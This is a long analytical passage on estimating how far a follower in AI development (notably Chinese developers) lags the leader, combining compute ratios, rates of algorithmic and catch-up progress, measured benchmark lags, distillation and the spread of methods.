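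Algorithmic progress can also be estimated from prices. *Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) measured how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell. It used open models, because competition keeps their prices close to costs, and divided out hardware improvement of about 1.3x a year, which left about 3x a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses its result for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which is 3.22x a year (90% interval 1.54x to 6.75x). With this figure, a tenfold compute ratio is worth 10.3 months (arithmetic). However, these are prices for running models, and a developer can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

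*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three well-known figures as halving times: eight months from Epoch AI, six months from Amodei and seven and a half months from *Price of Progress*. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch AI's figure concerns pre-training compute, Amodei's is a guess about training costs, and the one from *Price of Progress* is based on the price of using finished models.

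By 2026, some estimates were much higher. An Epoch AI essay reviewed the literature and gave a best guess of about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Using these figures, a tenfold compute ratio works out to a lead of 7.3 months, or 5.1 to 12.6 months across the interval. The 10x estimate is higher because it reflects post-training, which the published estimates capture poorly because developers disclose little about how much compute they use for it. Individual post-training methods have often had the same effect as 5x to 30x more training compute. The essay calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and presents the figure as a personal judgement. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3x to 60x.

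Newer evidence also suggests that the rate varies by task. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks to estimate the highest scores that models typically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. The limits fitted to earlier models held for later ones on four of the six benchmarks, with errors below 2%, but the limit on mathematical reasoning kept rising.

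If the score achievable with a given amount of compute does not rise over time, a is close to zero and a tenfold ratio again corresponds to a lead of 18.4 months. Limited room for improvement on some benchmarks could partly explain the finding, but it is still hard to reconcile with a uniform gain of 6x or 10x a year. A single value of a may describe progress in mathematics but overstate it elsewhere.

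### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Most of these studies try to measure how much algorithmic progress improves the best models. A follower that matches one of the leader's older models has an easier task, because someone has already done it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) treats progress in improving the best models and progress in matching older ones as separate rates. The paper is by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

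Frontier progress is how quickly better algorithms raise the best available capability for a given growth in compute. Measuring it requires answering a hypothetical question, such as what researchers in 2012 could have built with a thousand times more compute. Researchers usually estimate this by training several small models with the old methods and extrapolating. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Researchers can calculate it from release dates, benchmark scores and compute estimates.

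The catch-up rate fits the time lead better. Suppose the leader first reached a certain capability T years ago, with compute of C · e^(−gT). Let c be the log rate of catch-up progress. The compute needed for that capability has since fallen by a factor of e^(cT), to C · e^(−(g + c)T). The follower has C / R, and setting the two equal gives:

T = ln R / (g + c)

This is the same formula with c in place of a. The two rates are equal if followers benefit only from algorithmic improvements that move the frontier. There are several reasons to expect c to be higher.

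Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, speeds up catch-up without moving the frontier. Suppose nobody has yet trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation can let a developer match the best existing model with less compute, but Epoch AI points out that it does not let anyone use 10²⁵ FLOP to build a better one. Compute records usually leave out the stronger model's compute, which makes catch-up look even faster.

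Better data also helps followers. An Epoch AI essay notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10x a year, efficiency would have improved about a million-fold between them, yet the two designs are not very different. The essay argues that much of the measured progress probably comes from carefully filtered data and data written by other models. A follower can buy some of this data or generate it with existing models. It also knows from the leader's success that a capability is possible, and the leader may have published some of its methods.

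A measured catch-up rate already includes all of these gains, so shortening a lead calculated from it to allow for distillation would count distillation twice.

### How fast followers have caught up

MIRI measured catch-up with models from 2023 to 2025, using a series of score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level, it selected the models that reached the score with less compute than any model before them, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope gives the rate at which the compute needed for that score fell. The median rate across levels was 16x a year, so the compute needed halved every 2.9 months. A geometric mean weighted toward the levels MIRI trusted most gave about 60x a year, a halving time of two months.

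At these rates, a tenfold compute ratio corresponds to a lead of 6.5 months and 4.9 months respectively (arithmetic). After considering other evidence, including slower falls in the cost of running models, MIRI settled on 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. A tenfold ratio then corresponds to 6.1 months, or 4.1 to 12.6 months across the interval (arithmetic).

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also contains a small test resembling the conversion of a compute ratio into months. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months apart. The newer model took roughly a tenth of the compute and scored higher. At 60x a year, reaching the older model's level with the newer model's compute should have taken 7.1 months. The comparison doesn't involve growth in the leader's compute, because it starts from one fixed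 model. The agreement is encouraging, but MIRI chose the pair partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time. The newer model also uses far more words to reach its answers, so it is more expensive to run.

The results at individual score levels are erratic, with a rate of about 2x a year at one level and 30,000x at another. A critic in the discussion of the post argued that the result depended heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Catching up with such a model is weak evidence about catching up with a more efficient leader. When MIRI repeated the calculation without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, and the critic withdrew the claim.

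Other factors can also make catch-up look faster than it is. Developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions may have leaked into the training data. Reasoning models do more computation when they answer a question, which training compute does not include. Errors in the compute estimates matter too, because the method picks out the models with the least compute for their score and includes some only because someone underestimated their compute. MIRI found and corrected two such cases, which had pushed the result as high as 200x a year.

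The two sides disagreed about the method but made similar predictions. MIRI predicted that the least compute needed for a score of 65 would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026. The critic predicted a fall of about 13-fold, but said this measure would overstate true progress. Using 13x instead of 20x raises the lead implied by a tenfold compute ratio only from 6.1 to 6.8 months (arithmetic). The critic also agreed that 3x a year is too low for catch-up.

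MIRI's lines pass through the most efficient models any developer has built, so they show how little compute the best follower needs. A follower with average methods needs more, so applying these rates to it in the formula underestimates its lag.

### What DeepSeek's models suggest

In an essay on export controls written shortly after DeepSeek released V3, Amodei put the yearly fall in the cost of training a model of a given quality at about 4x, up from the 1.68x his team had published in 2020. He called the new figure a guess and did not show how he arrived at it. It may also include cheaper hardware, because he applies it to training costs and says the older figure left hardware out. In that case, adding it to growth in FLOP would count better chips twice. Dividing 4x by the 1.3x yearly improvement in hardware from *Price of Progress* leaves 3.1x for algorithms, close to the usual 3x (arithmetic).

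Amodei used the rate to judge whether V3 was unusually cheap. After about a year of progress at 4x a year, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should cost three to four times less to train. He judged V3 worse than those models by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, which brings the expected saving to about eightfold. He concluded that DeepSeek's costs were on the existing trend at best. He thought V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained well ahead on some tasks, such as practical coding. Amodei has an interest in this conclusion, since he runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend restrictions on chip sales to China.

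Amodei's estimated lag of 7 to 10 months can serve as a rough check on the formula. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o1 as DeepSeek used for R1. If compute grows 4.5x a year and algorithms improve 3x to 4x, that ratio converts to 9.6 to 10.6 months (arithmetic), close to Amodei's estimate. Compute growth alone would give 18.4 months. The true lag in early 2025 was probably somewhat longer than his figure, because V3 only came close to the older models. The result also depends on which compute ratio is used. Amodei thought that DeepSeek's whole stock of chips was two to three times smaller than those of the major American developers, which would equal only three to five months if effective compute grows 13.5x a year (arithmetic).

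The gap was much shorter for R1, which DeepSeek released four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models. That is close to the 4.9 months that MIRI's fastest rate gives for a tenfold ratio. Amodei attributes the short gap to the newness of reasoning training, so it may not be evidence for a catch-up rate of 60x a year. He argued that every developer was still spending little on reasoning training, so an increase from $0.1 million to $1 million brought large gains, and any company with a strong pre-trained model could afford that. He expected the compute ratio to matter again once developers scaled up reasoning training to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

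## The case for measuring the lag directly

An analyst can measure how far a follower's models are behind the leader's by taking the follower's best test score, finding when the leader first reached that score, and counting the months since. This requires neither a compute ratio nor a rate of algorithmic progress, both of which are uncertain.

A measured lag also reflects causes that the formula leaves out. A follower may have older methods or poorer data, or it may be unusually good at getting results from little compute. These differences affect its scores, and therefore the lag, even if nobody has identified them.

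### How the measurement works

Epoch AI used this method to compare Chinese and American models released between 2023 and the end of 2025. It scored them on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its combined benchmark score. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each country, list every model that had the country's highest score when it came out. Epoch AI dropped the first model on each list because it was probably not at the true frontier.
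2. For each day, take the best Chinese score so far and find the last day on which the best American score was no higher. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. The time since that day is the lag.
3. Average the lag over all the days.

The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The maximum comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops. A lag measured on a single day therefore depends heavily on release dates, which is why Epoch AI averages over time.

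The result is a time lead, not a catch-up time. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and no Chinese model had surpassed it by the end of that year. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, is ahead of o3 on Epoch AI's scores from May 2026. That catch-up took about nine months, and nobody could have measured it in April 2025.

### What the measurements show

Epoch AI also measures how far open models lag behind closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. This comparison overlaps with the one between Chinese and American models, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the American frontier models are closed.

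The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), runs its own tests and analyses them like a school exam. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to each field, such as mathematics or software engineering. It then looks for the older American model whose ability is closest to the follower's. CAISI applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applies the same method to an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June.

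The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a lag only for hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks and several simulated computer networks that a model must break into step by step. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

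The table adds two newer results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and an Epoch AI estimate from October 2025. The lag for GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests is calculated from release dates.

| Source | Models compared | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, 2023 to 2025 | ECI | 7 (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 |
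| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Five fields | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | Four fields | 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

These lags show no clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking skills was six to ten months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed, while Epoch AI found that the overall gap between open and closed models had grown slightly. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) describes a steady gap of about six months and expects it to stay between six and nine.

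Lambert is also surprised that American developers' much larger resources have not visibly widened the gap, and he suggests that performance may rise only with the logarithm of compute. The formula already assumes something similar. If effective compute grows 13.5x a year, doubling the compute ratio adds only 3.2 months to the lead. The measurements in the table differ from each other by more than that, so the ratio could double without a noticeable change in the measured lag.

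### Why one gap gives both four months and seven

The four-month lag of open models in 2026 corresponds to an average gap of 8 ECI points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take 6.9 months, or 6.4 months at 15 points a year. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

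Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them on many random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. An open model can therefore count as having caught up even when the closed model is probably better. When Epoch AI required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

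For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. The first closed model to pass that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which scores 153.5. By central estimates, then, the lag was five months. But the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap widely. If the 5% rule treats them as equal, the lag is counted from 11 December at the earliest, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and the calculated lag falls to 4.3 months or less.

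The remaining difference of a few weeks could arise because the frontier rises in jumps, while 14 points a year is the slope of a straight line through them. Six to seven months is the better figure to compare with the formula, because the formula calculates when the two sides were equal. The four-month figure shows how recently the closed frontier was still statistically indistinguishable from today's best open model.

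The October 2025 estimate has a similar mismatch, with a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points. It is harder to interpret because the scale has since changed. At the time, Epoch AI described 7 points as about the gap between o3 and GPT-5, but in its May 2026 scores those two models are less than 3 points apart.

### Running the formula backwards

A measured lag and a compute ratio together imply a growth rate. Rearranging T = ln R / (g + a) gives

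yearly growth factor of effective compute = R^(1/T)

where T is in years. A tenfold ratio with a seven-month lag implies growth of 10^(12/7), or 52x a year. If compute grows 4.5x a year, the remaining 11.5x comes from better algorithms and anything else that helps the follower catch up. The table gives the results for other lags, all for a tenfold ratio and the same growth in compute (arithmetic).

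| Measured lag in months | Total growth per year | Growth without compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000x | 222x |
| 6 | 100x | 22x |
| 7 | 52x | 11.5x |
| 8 | 32x | 7x |
| 10 | 16x | 3.5x |
| 14 | 7.2x | 1.6x |
| 18.4 | 4.5x | 1x |

A lag of seven months fits a recent best guess of about 10x a year for algorithmic progress, and a lag of ten months fits the older figure of 3x. A lag of four months would require faster progress than almost any published estimate. The measured lags therefore agree reasonably well with the effective compute view. They are hard to reconcile with dividing by raw compute growth alone, which gives a lag of more than 18 months.

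Calculating backward from the lag to the rate of algorithmic progress is a poor way to estimate that rate. The lag is in the exponent, so using ten months instead of six changes the implied rate by a factor of six. The same relationship is an advantage when calculating forward from the rate to the lead, because a sixfold error in the rate moves the estimated lead by only four months.

The result also depends on the compute ratio. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* combines a lag of six and a half months with an American advantage of about 16x in computing power. These figures imply growth of 167x a year, or 37x excluding growth in compute. By the same calculation, a ratio of 5 and a lag of seven months would imply only 3.5x a year excluding growth in compute.

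### The short lag of DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, and Epoch AI dates the full o1 to 17 December. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months after the first models and 1.1 months after the full o1. The lag depends on which of these models R1 matched. Epoch AI gives R1 an ECI score of 139.3, and in a later edition of the index, o1-mini scores 136.6 and o1 scores 142.7. R1 seems to have passed o1-mini without quite reaching o1, so 4.3 months is closer to the actual lag.

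Epoch AI guesses that o1 used ten times as much compute as R1. With a lag of 4.3 months, that ratio implies total growth of about 645x a year. Dividing out compute growth of 4.5x a year leaves 143x from other sources. Dividing by 4.5 may be too much, because OpenAI may have trained o1-preview and o1 with similar amounts of compute, in which case its compute did not grow between September and December. If OpenAI used only five times as much compute as DeepSeek, growth from other sources falls to 20x a year. If the lag is counted from December instead of September, the tenfold ratio works out to total growth of about 55 billion-fold a year, which is meaningless as a growth rate.

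R1 was also an unusual case, because the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time of its release. Amodei attributed this to reasoning training being new.

A newer pair gives an equally extreme result. Kimi K2.5 came out 5.7 months after GPT-5 and scores 1.8 points lower, which is well within the uncertainty of both scores. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used about 11 times as much, 6.6 × 10²⁵, for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Both models are fixed, so the leader's compute growth does not affect the calculation, and the compute needed to reach a given score would have fallen by about 170x a year. Using xAI's Grok 4 instead of GPT-5 gives more than 3,000x, because xAI used far more compute for a slightly lower score (arithmetic). A lag averaged over many models and many months is much safer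 to use in the formula than any single pair.

### Training aimed at the tests

A measured lag is only as reliable as the tests used to measure it. V4 Pro matched American models about two months older in DeepSeek's own results, but in CAISI's tests it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

The two sets of tests differ most on tasks that DeepSeek did not report. On three public mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96% to 97%, slightly above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them for their results. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Z.ai described its coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, well below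 the older Opus 4.6.

The difference between public and private tests extends beyond these two models. Open models are roughly four to six months behind closed ones on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. The method counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each of a series of fixed scores, usually five percentage points apart. The lag is probably longer on private tests because developers of open models tune them more heavily for public tests, or fail to remove all the test questions from their training data. Epoch AI cites such tuning as one reason its four-month figure may be too low.

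People who prefer to measure the lag can reply that this is an argument for better tests, and that private tests already exist. But private tests can overstate the lag. To keep the questions secret, evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running the models on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. CAISI belongs to the government of one of the two competitors, but its finding on GLM-5.2's hacking skills matches AISI's result on short tasks. In both, the model was level with Opus 4.6, which is four months older.

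With a tenfold compute ratio, lags of eight to ten months imply that sources other than compute contribute growth of 3.5x to 7x a year, well within published estimates of algorithmic progress. Lags of four to six months imply 22x to 222x. Public benchmarks may therefore account for much of the apparent conflict between short measured lags and the formula.

### Models that developers keep back

The dates in these comparisons are mostly release dates, and leading developers do not always release their best models. Epoch AI attributes this to safety, commercial and competitive reasons, and says it too may make its lag an underestimate. Outsiders don't know how long each developer waits to release a finished model, but if the leader waits three months longer than the follower, the lag between the models they have built is three months longer than the lag between their releases.

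AISI measures the lag because hackers could use an open model with its safeguards removed, so the time defenders have to prepare depends on when open models come out. For a military or research competition, the best model each side has internally is more relevant.

The lag can also leave out a recent jump by the leader, because it covers only levels the follower has already reached. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking skill with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026. It warns that its lag of four to seven months does not predict whether open models will match those jumps. In CAISI's tests of attacks on the Chrome browser's engine for running web code, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

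### What would happen at a different ratio

A government deciding whether to sell chips to a rival already knows the current lag, but it needs to know what the lag would be after the sale. It cannot get this from past lags, because the sale would produce a compute ratio that nobody has observed yet.

One reply is to use the measured lag to set the growth rate in the formula. If the lag is T₀ at today's ratio R₀, and the growth rate stays the same, it cancels out:

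T₁ = T₀ · ln R₁ / ln R₀

If the lag is seven months at a ratio of 10, halving the ratio to 5 would shorten the lag to 4.9 months, and doubling it to 20 would lengthen the lag to 9.1. By the same calculation, the fall from 10 to 9.8 in Alexander's example would shorten the lead by about two days, instead of five at the raw rate. This version needs no estimate of algorithmic progress, but it assumes that compute explains the whole lag and that everything else that helps the follower stays the same.

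The second assumption is doubtful. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely, for example through distillation. It suggests that if American developers held back new models for six more months, Chinese developers would also lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap might hardly change. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

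An estimate of the lag without American help has to come from a model. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would mean a lead of about 13 months without distillation. These two numbers imply growth of 12.9x a year, almost the same as the 13.5x obtained by multiplying compute growth of 4.5x by algorithmic progress of 3x.

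## Whether the follower gets the leader's algorithmic gains

If compute grows 4.5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, a tenfold compute ratio equals a lead of 10.6 months when the follower has the leader's algorithms and 18.4 months when its algorithms are as old as its compute. Real followers are probably somewhere in between, and adding one term to the formula accounts for them.

### A follower with older algorithms

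Let d be the algorithm delay, the number of years by which the follower's algorithms are behind the leader's. If the leader's algorithms have efficiency S today, the follower's have efficiency S · e^(−ad), and its effective compute is S · e^(−ad) · C / R. The leader's effective compute t years ago was S · C · e^(−(g + a)t), as before. The time lead T is the value of t at which the two are equal:

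S · C · e^(−(g + a)T) = S · e^(−ad) · C / R

S and C cancel, and taking logarithms gives (g + a)T = ln R + ad. Hence:

**T = (ln R + a · d) / (g + a)**

With d = 0, this is the formula for effective compute. If the follower's algorithms are as old as its compute budget, then d = T and the equation becomes (g + a)T = ln R + aT. The aT on each side cancels, which leaves the raw formula, T = ln R / g. The raw formula therefore holds however fast algorithms improve, as long as the follower is equally far behind in algorithms and in compute.

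If the leader has ten times the follower's compute and the follower gets the leader's algorithms six months late, the lead is (2.303 + 1.099 × 0.5) / 2.603 = 1.096 years, or 13.1 months. Six months of algorithmic progress at 3x a year is equivalent to 1.73 times as much compute, so the follower is as far behind as it would be with the leader's current algorithms and a compute ratio of 17.3.

The table gives the lead calculated for a tenfold compute ratio and compute growth of 4.5x a year, with algorithms improving 3x or 10x a year.

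| Algorithm delay in months | Lead in months at 3x a year | Lead in months at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 9.1 |
| 6 | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| 12 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| 18.4 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| 24 | 20.7 | 21.8 |

Faster algorithmic progress shortens the lead only if the follower trails the leader by less time in algorithms than in compute. If it trails by more time in algorithms, faster progress lengthens the lead. A delay in getting new methods also matters more when algorithms improve quickly. If they improve 10x a year, a follower that gets new methods a year late is twice as far behind as one that gets them immediately.

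A follower with better algorithms than the leader has a negative d. Its algorithms would have to be 25 months ahead to cancel a tenfold compute ratio if algorithms improve 3x a year, or 12 months ahead if they improve 10x a year (arithmetic).

### How quickly methods spread

AI Futures Project argues that the delay is short because companies cannot keep their methods secret. Competitors learn from using a model and from reading the papers and documentation that come with it. They also hire each other's researchers and ask them about technical details. AI Futures Project says this is why all the big American and Chinese companies are within about a year of each other.

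If the follower got the leader's algorithms a full year late, a tenfold compute ratio would be worth 15.7 months of lead. But companies can also have similar algorithms because they discovered the same methods independently. How the follower got its algorithms does not affect the present lead, because the formula uses only their age. It does affect what tighter security would achieve, since security can stop leaks but not independent discovery. AI Futures Project expects both countries to tighten security but doubts that leaks will stop by 2027 or 2028, partly because many researchers would quit if their employers isolated them on a military base without phones.

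*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) begins with a model in which everyone gets new methods at the same time, so d = 0. Better methods let more developers reach a given level of performance, but they also raise the level the leader can reach. The leader therefore stays ahead, unless performance has a ceiling. Reading handwritten digits has such a ceiling, since classifiers passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and later improvements hardly mattered.

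Pilz and colleagues then drop the assumption of equal access. In 2019, OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms, but in 2023 it published almost none of these details for GPT-4. They conclude that algorithmic advances are increasingly concentrated at the leading developers and spread mainly when employees change companies. They describe much the same channels as AI Futures Project but expect less to spread through them. Neither publication measures how long the methods take to spread.

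Epoch AI's April 2026 essay on developers with little compute gives examples of how quickly followers have reproduced leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. The team's program, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and took about half the compute to train. Reasoning models spread faster. Several developers followed OpenAI's o1 within months, and Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement.

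A tenfold compute ratio is worth 10.8 months of lead if the delay is two weeks, and 13.6 months if it is seven months (arithmetic). Both delays are probably too short, because they start when the leader announced its result, while d starts when the leader began using the method. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had finished o1 some time before announcing it. RoseTTAFold also never quite matched AlphaFold 2.

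A follower that knows a method must still train a model with it, and the leader moves further ahead during that training run, which takes three months in Epoch AI's example. The follower also has to find out which details matter. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would be odd if they could simply copy finished methods. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold compute gap. With that gap, the formula puts even a follower that copied every method instantly 10.6 months behind, because copying removes the algorithm delay but doesn't change the compute ratio.

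A follower might also try to invent better methods than the leader's, and Epoch AI gives some reasons this could work. A shortage of compute pushes developers to be efficient, and a failed experiment costs less when training runs are small. However, developers need compute to test whether a method works at scale, and the leaders have more of it. The leaders also pay more, with junior researchers earning about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and both had plenty of compute. Since the leader can also copy the follower, especially when the follower publishes its models, the follower would find it hard to stay 25 months ahead in algorithms.

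AI Futures Project reaches the same conclusion about talent. In its model of AI-automated research, a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, speed up progress by only 25 times because they run short of compute for experiments. It concludes that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would barely matter, which seems too strong. If research speed rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, the same figures imply that four times as many researchers would work about 1.9 times as fast (arithmetic). Such an advantage would still take years to cancel a tenfold compute ratio.

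### Differences in efficiency between developers

If methods spread quickly, developers should get similar results from the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted an equation that relates a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. The release period captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures lasting differences between companies.

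Shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the first period and the last, which works out to roughly 3.5x a year. But some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as the small developers used as the baseline. Mertens and colleagues infer that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume.

These estimates of developer efficiency do not translate easily into a value of d. The most efficient developers were Nvidia and Microsoft, which did not lead the field in capability. OpenAI was an estimated 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek, which would add about seven months to the lead at 13.5x growth a year (arithmetic). But the estimate for OpenAI is so uncertain that it could be no more efficient than a small developer. Efficiency also varies within companies, by a factor of 41 between the 90th and the 10th percentile of models, so no single algorithm delay applies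 to all of a developer's models. Finally, the developer term includes data and teacher models as well as algorithms.

The same study attributes 80% to 90% of frontier models' performance to compute, which seems to support the raw view. But that share depends on two doubtful choices. The study treats Meta's Llama 2 70B as the best model released up to September 2023, although OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March with about 26 times the compute (arithmetic). It also puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, at least eight times what Epoch AI's estimates suggest. Both choices exaggerate how much compute grew, and so how much of the improvement it explains. The study also excludes reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues found that compute still dominated when they left out the models with the least certain estimates.

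### Methods that help more at larger scale

The formula with d assumes that a method multiplies effective compute by the same factor in every training run. Some methods save far more compute in large runs than in small ones, so a follower with smaller runs can have the leader's methods and still gain less from them.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions account for the progress in language models between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a model and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. They did this on a small transformer with five kinds of component:

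- activation functions, the simple formulas applied inside the network
- positional encodings, which represent the order of the words
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range
- learning-rate schedules, which set how strongly the model changes at each step of training
- optimisers, the rules that decide how to change it

Most of these improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the move to the transformer, they made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlap. Both numbers are far below the gain of about 22,000x that Ho and colleagues estimated for the whole period.

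Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 29 million parameters and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute they assign to a notable 2023 model, and got a 352-fold advantage. They also compared a modern transformer with one that used older versions of four components, and found that the modern one's advantage barely changed with scale.

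Gundlach and colleagues found one other gain that depends on scale, from a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Kaplan scaling, the guidance from 2020, favoured larger models. Chinchilla scaling, from 2022, showed that developers should increase model size and data equally. Following the older rule wastes little compute in small runs but much more in large ones. They calculated that switching to the newer rule gave a 3.7x gain by 2023, assuming developers had followed the older one.

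Gains that do not depend on scale contribute another 2.6x, for a total of about 3,360x. The transformer and the change in scaling rule account for 88% of that total on a log scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20x.

Growth in compute could also explain why algorithms seem to improve every year. The compute used for notable models grew 4.1x a year. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, that advantage rises every year even if nobody invents anything new. A plot of efficiency against release date would then show what looks like steady algorithmic progress, although the growth in compute caused it.

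The measured rate also depends on the design chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of growing transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each word. The efficiency of these models grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at twice the efficiency of ordinary transformers because the calculation assumes that a mixture of experts always halves the compute needed.

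The study's main weakness is how far it extrapolates. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusions cover models with up to 10²³. Over that range, a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the estimate. The totals also changed between versions of the paper. An earlier abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930x for the period up to 2023, about twice the later figure. But the share of progress due to methods that depend on scale was close to 90% in both versions.

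### What scale dependence does to the lead

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency depends only on the size of the training run, so that multiplying compute by R multiplies efficiency by R^s. If the follower has a compute ratio of R against it, the gap in effective compute is R^(1 + s), because the follower runs the same methods at a smaller scale and gets less from them. The leader's effective compute grows at the log rate (1 + s)g, because its efficiency rises as its compute does. The numerator and the denominator both grow by the factor 1 + s, which cancels:

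T = (1 + s) · ln R / ((1 + s) · g) = ln R / g

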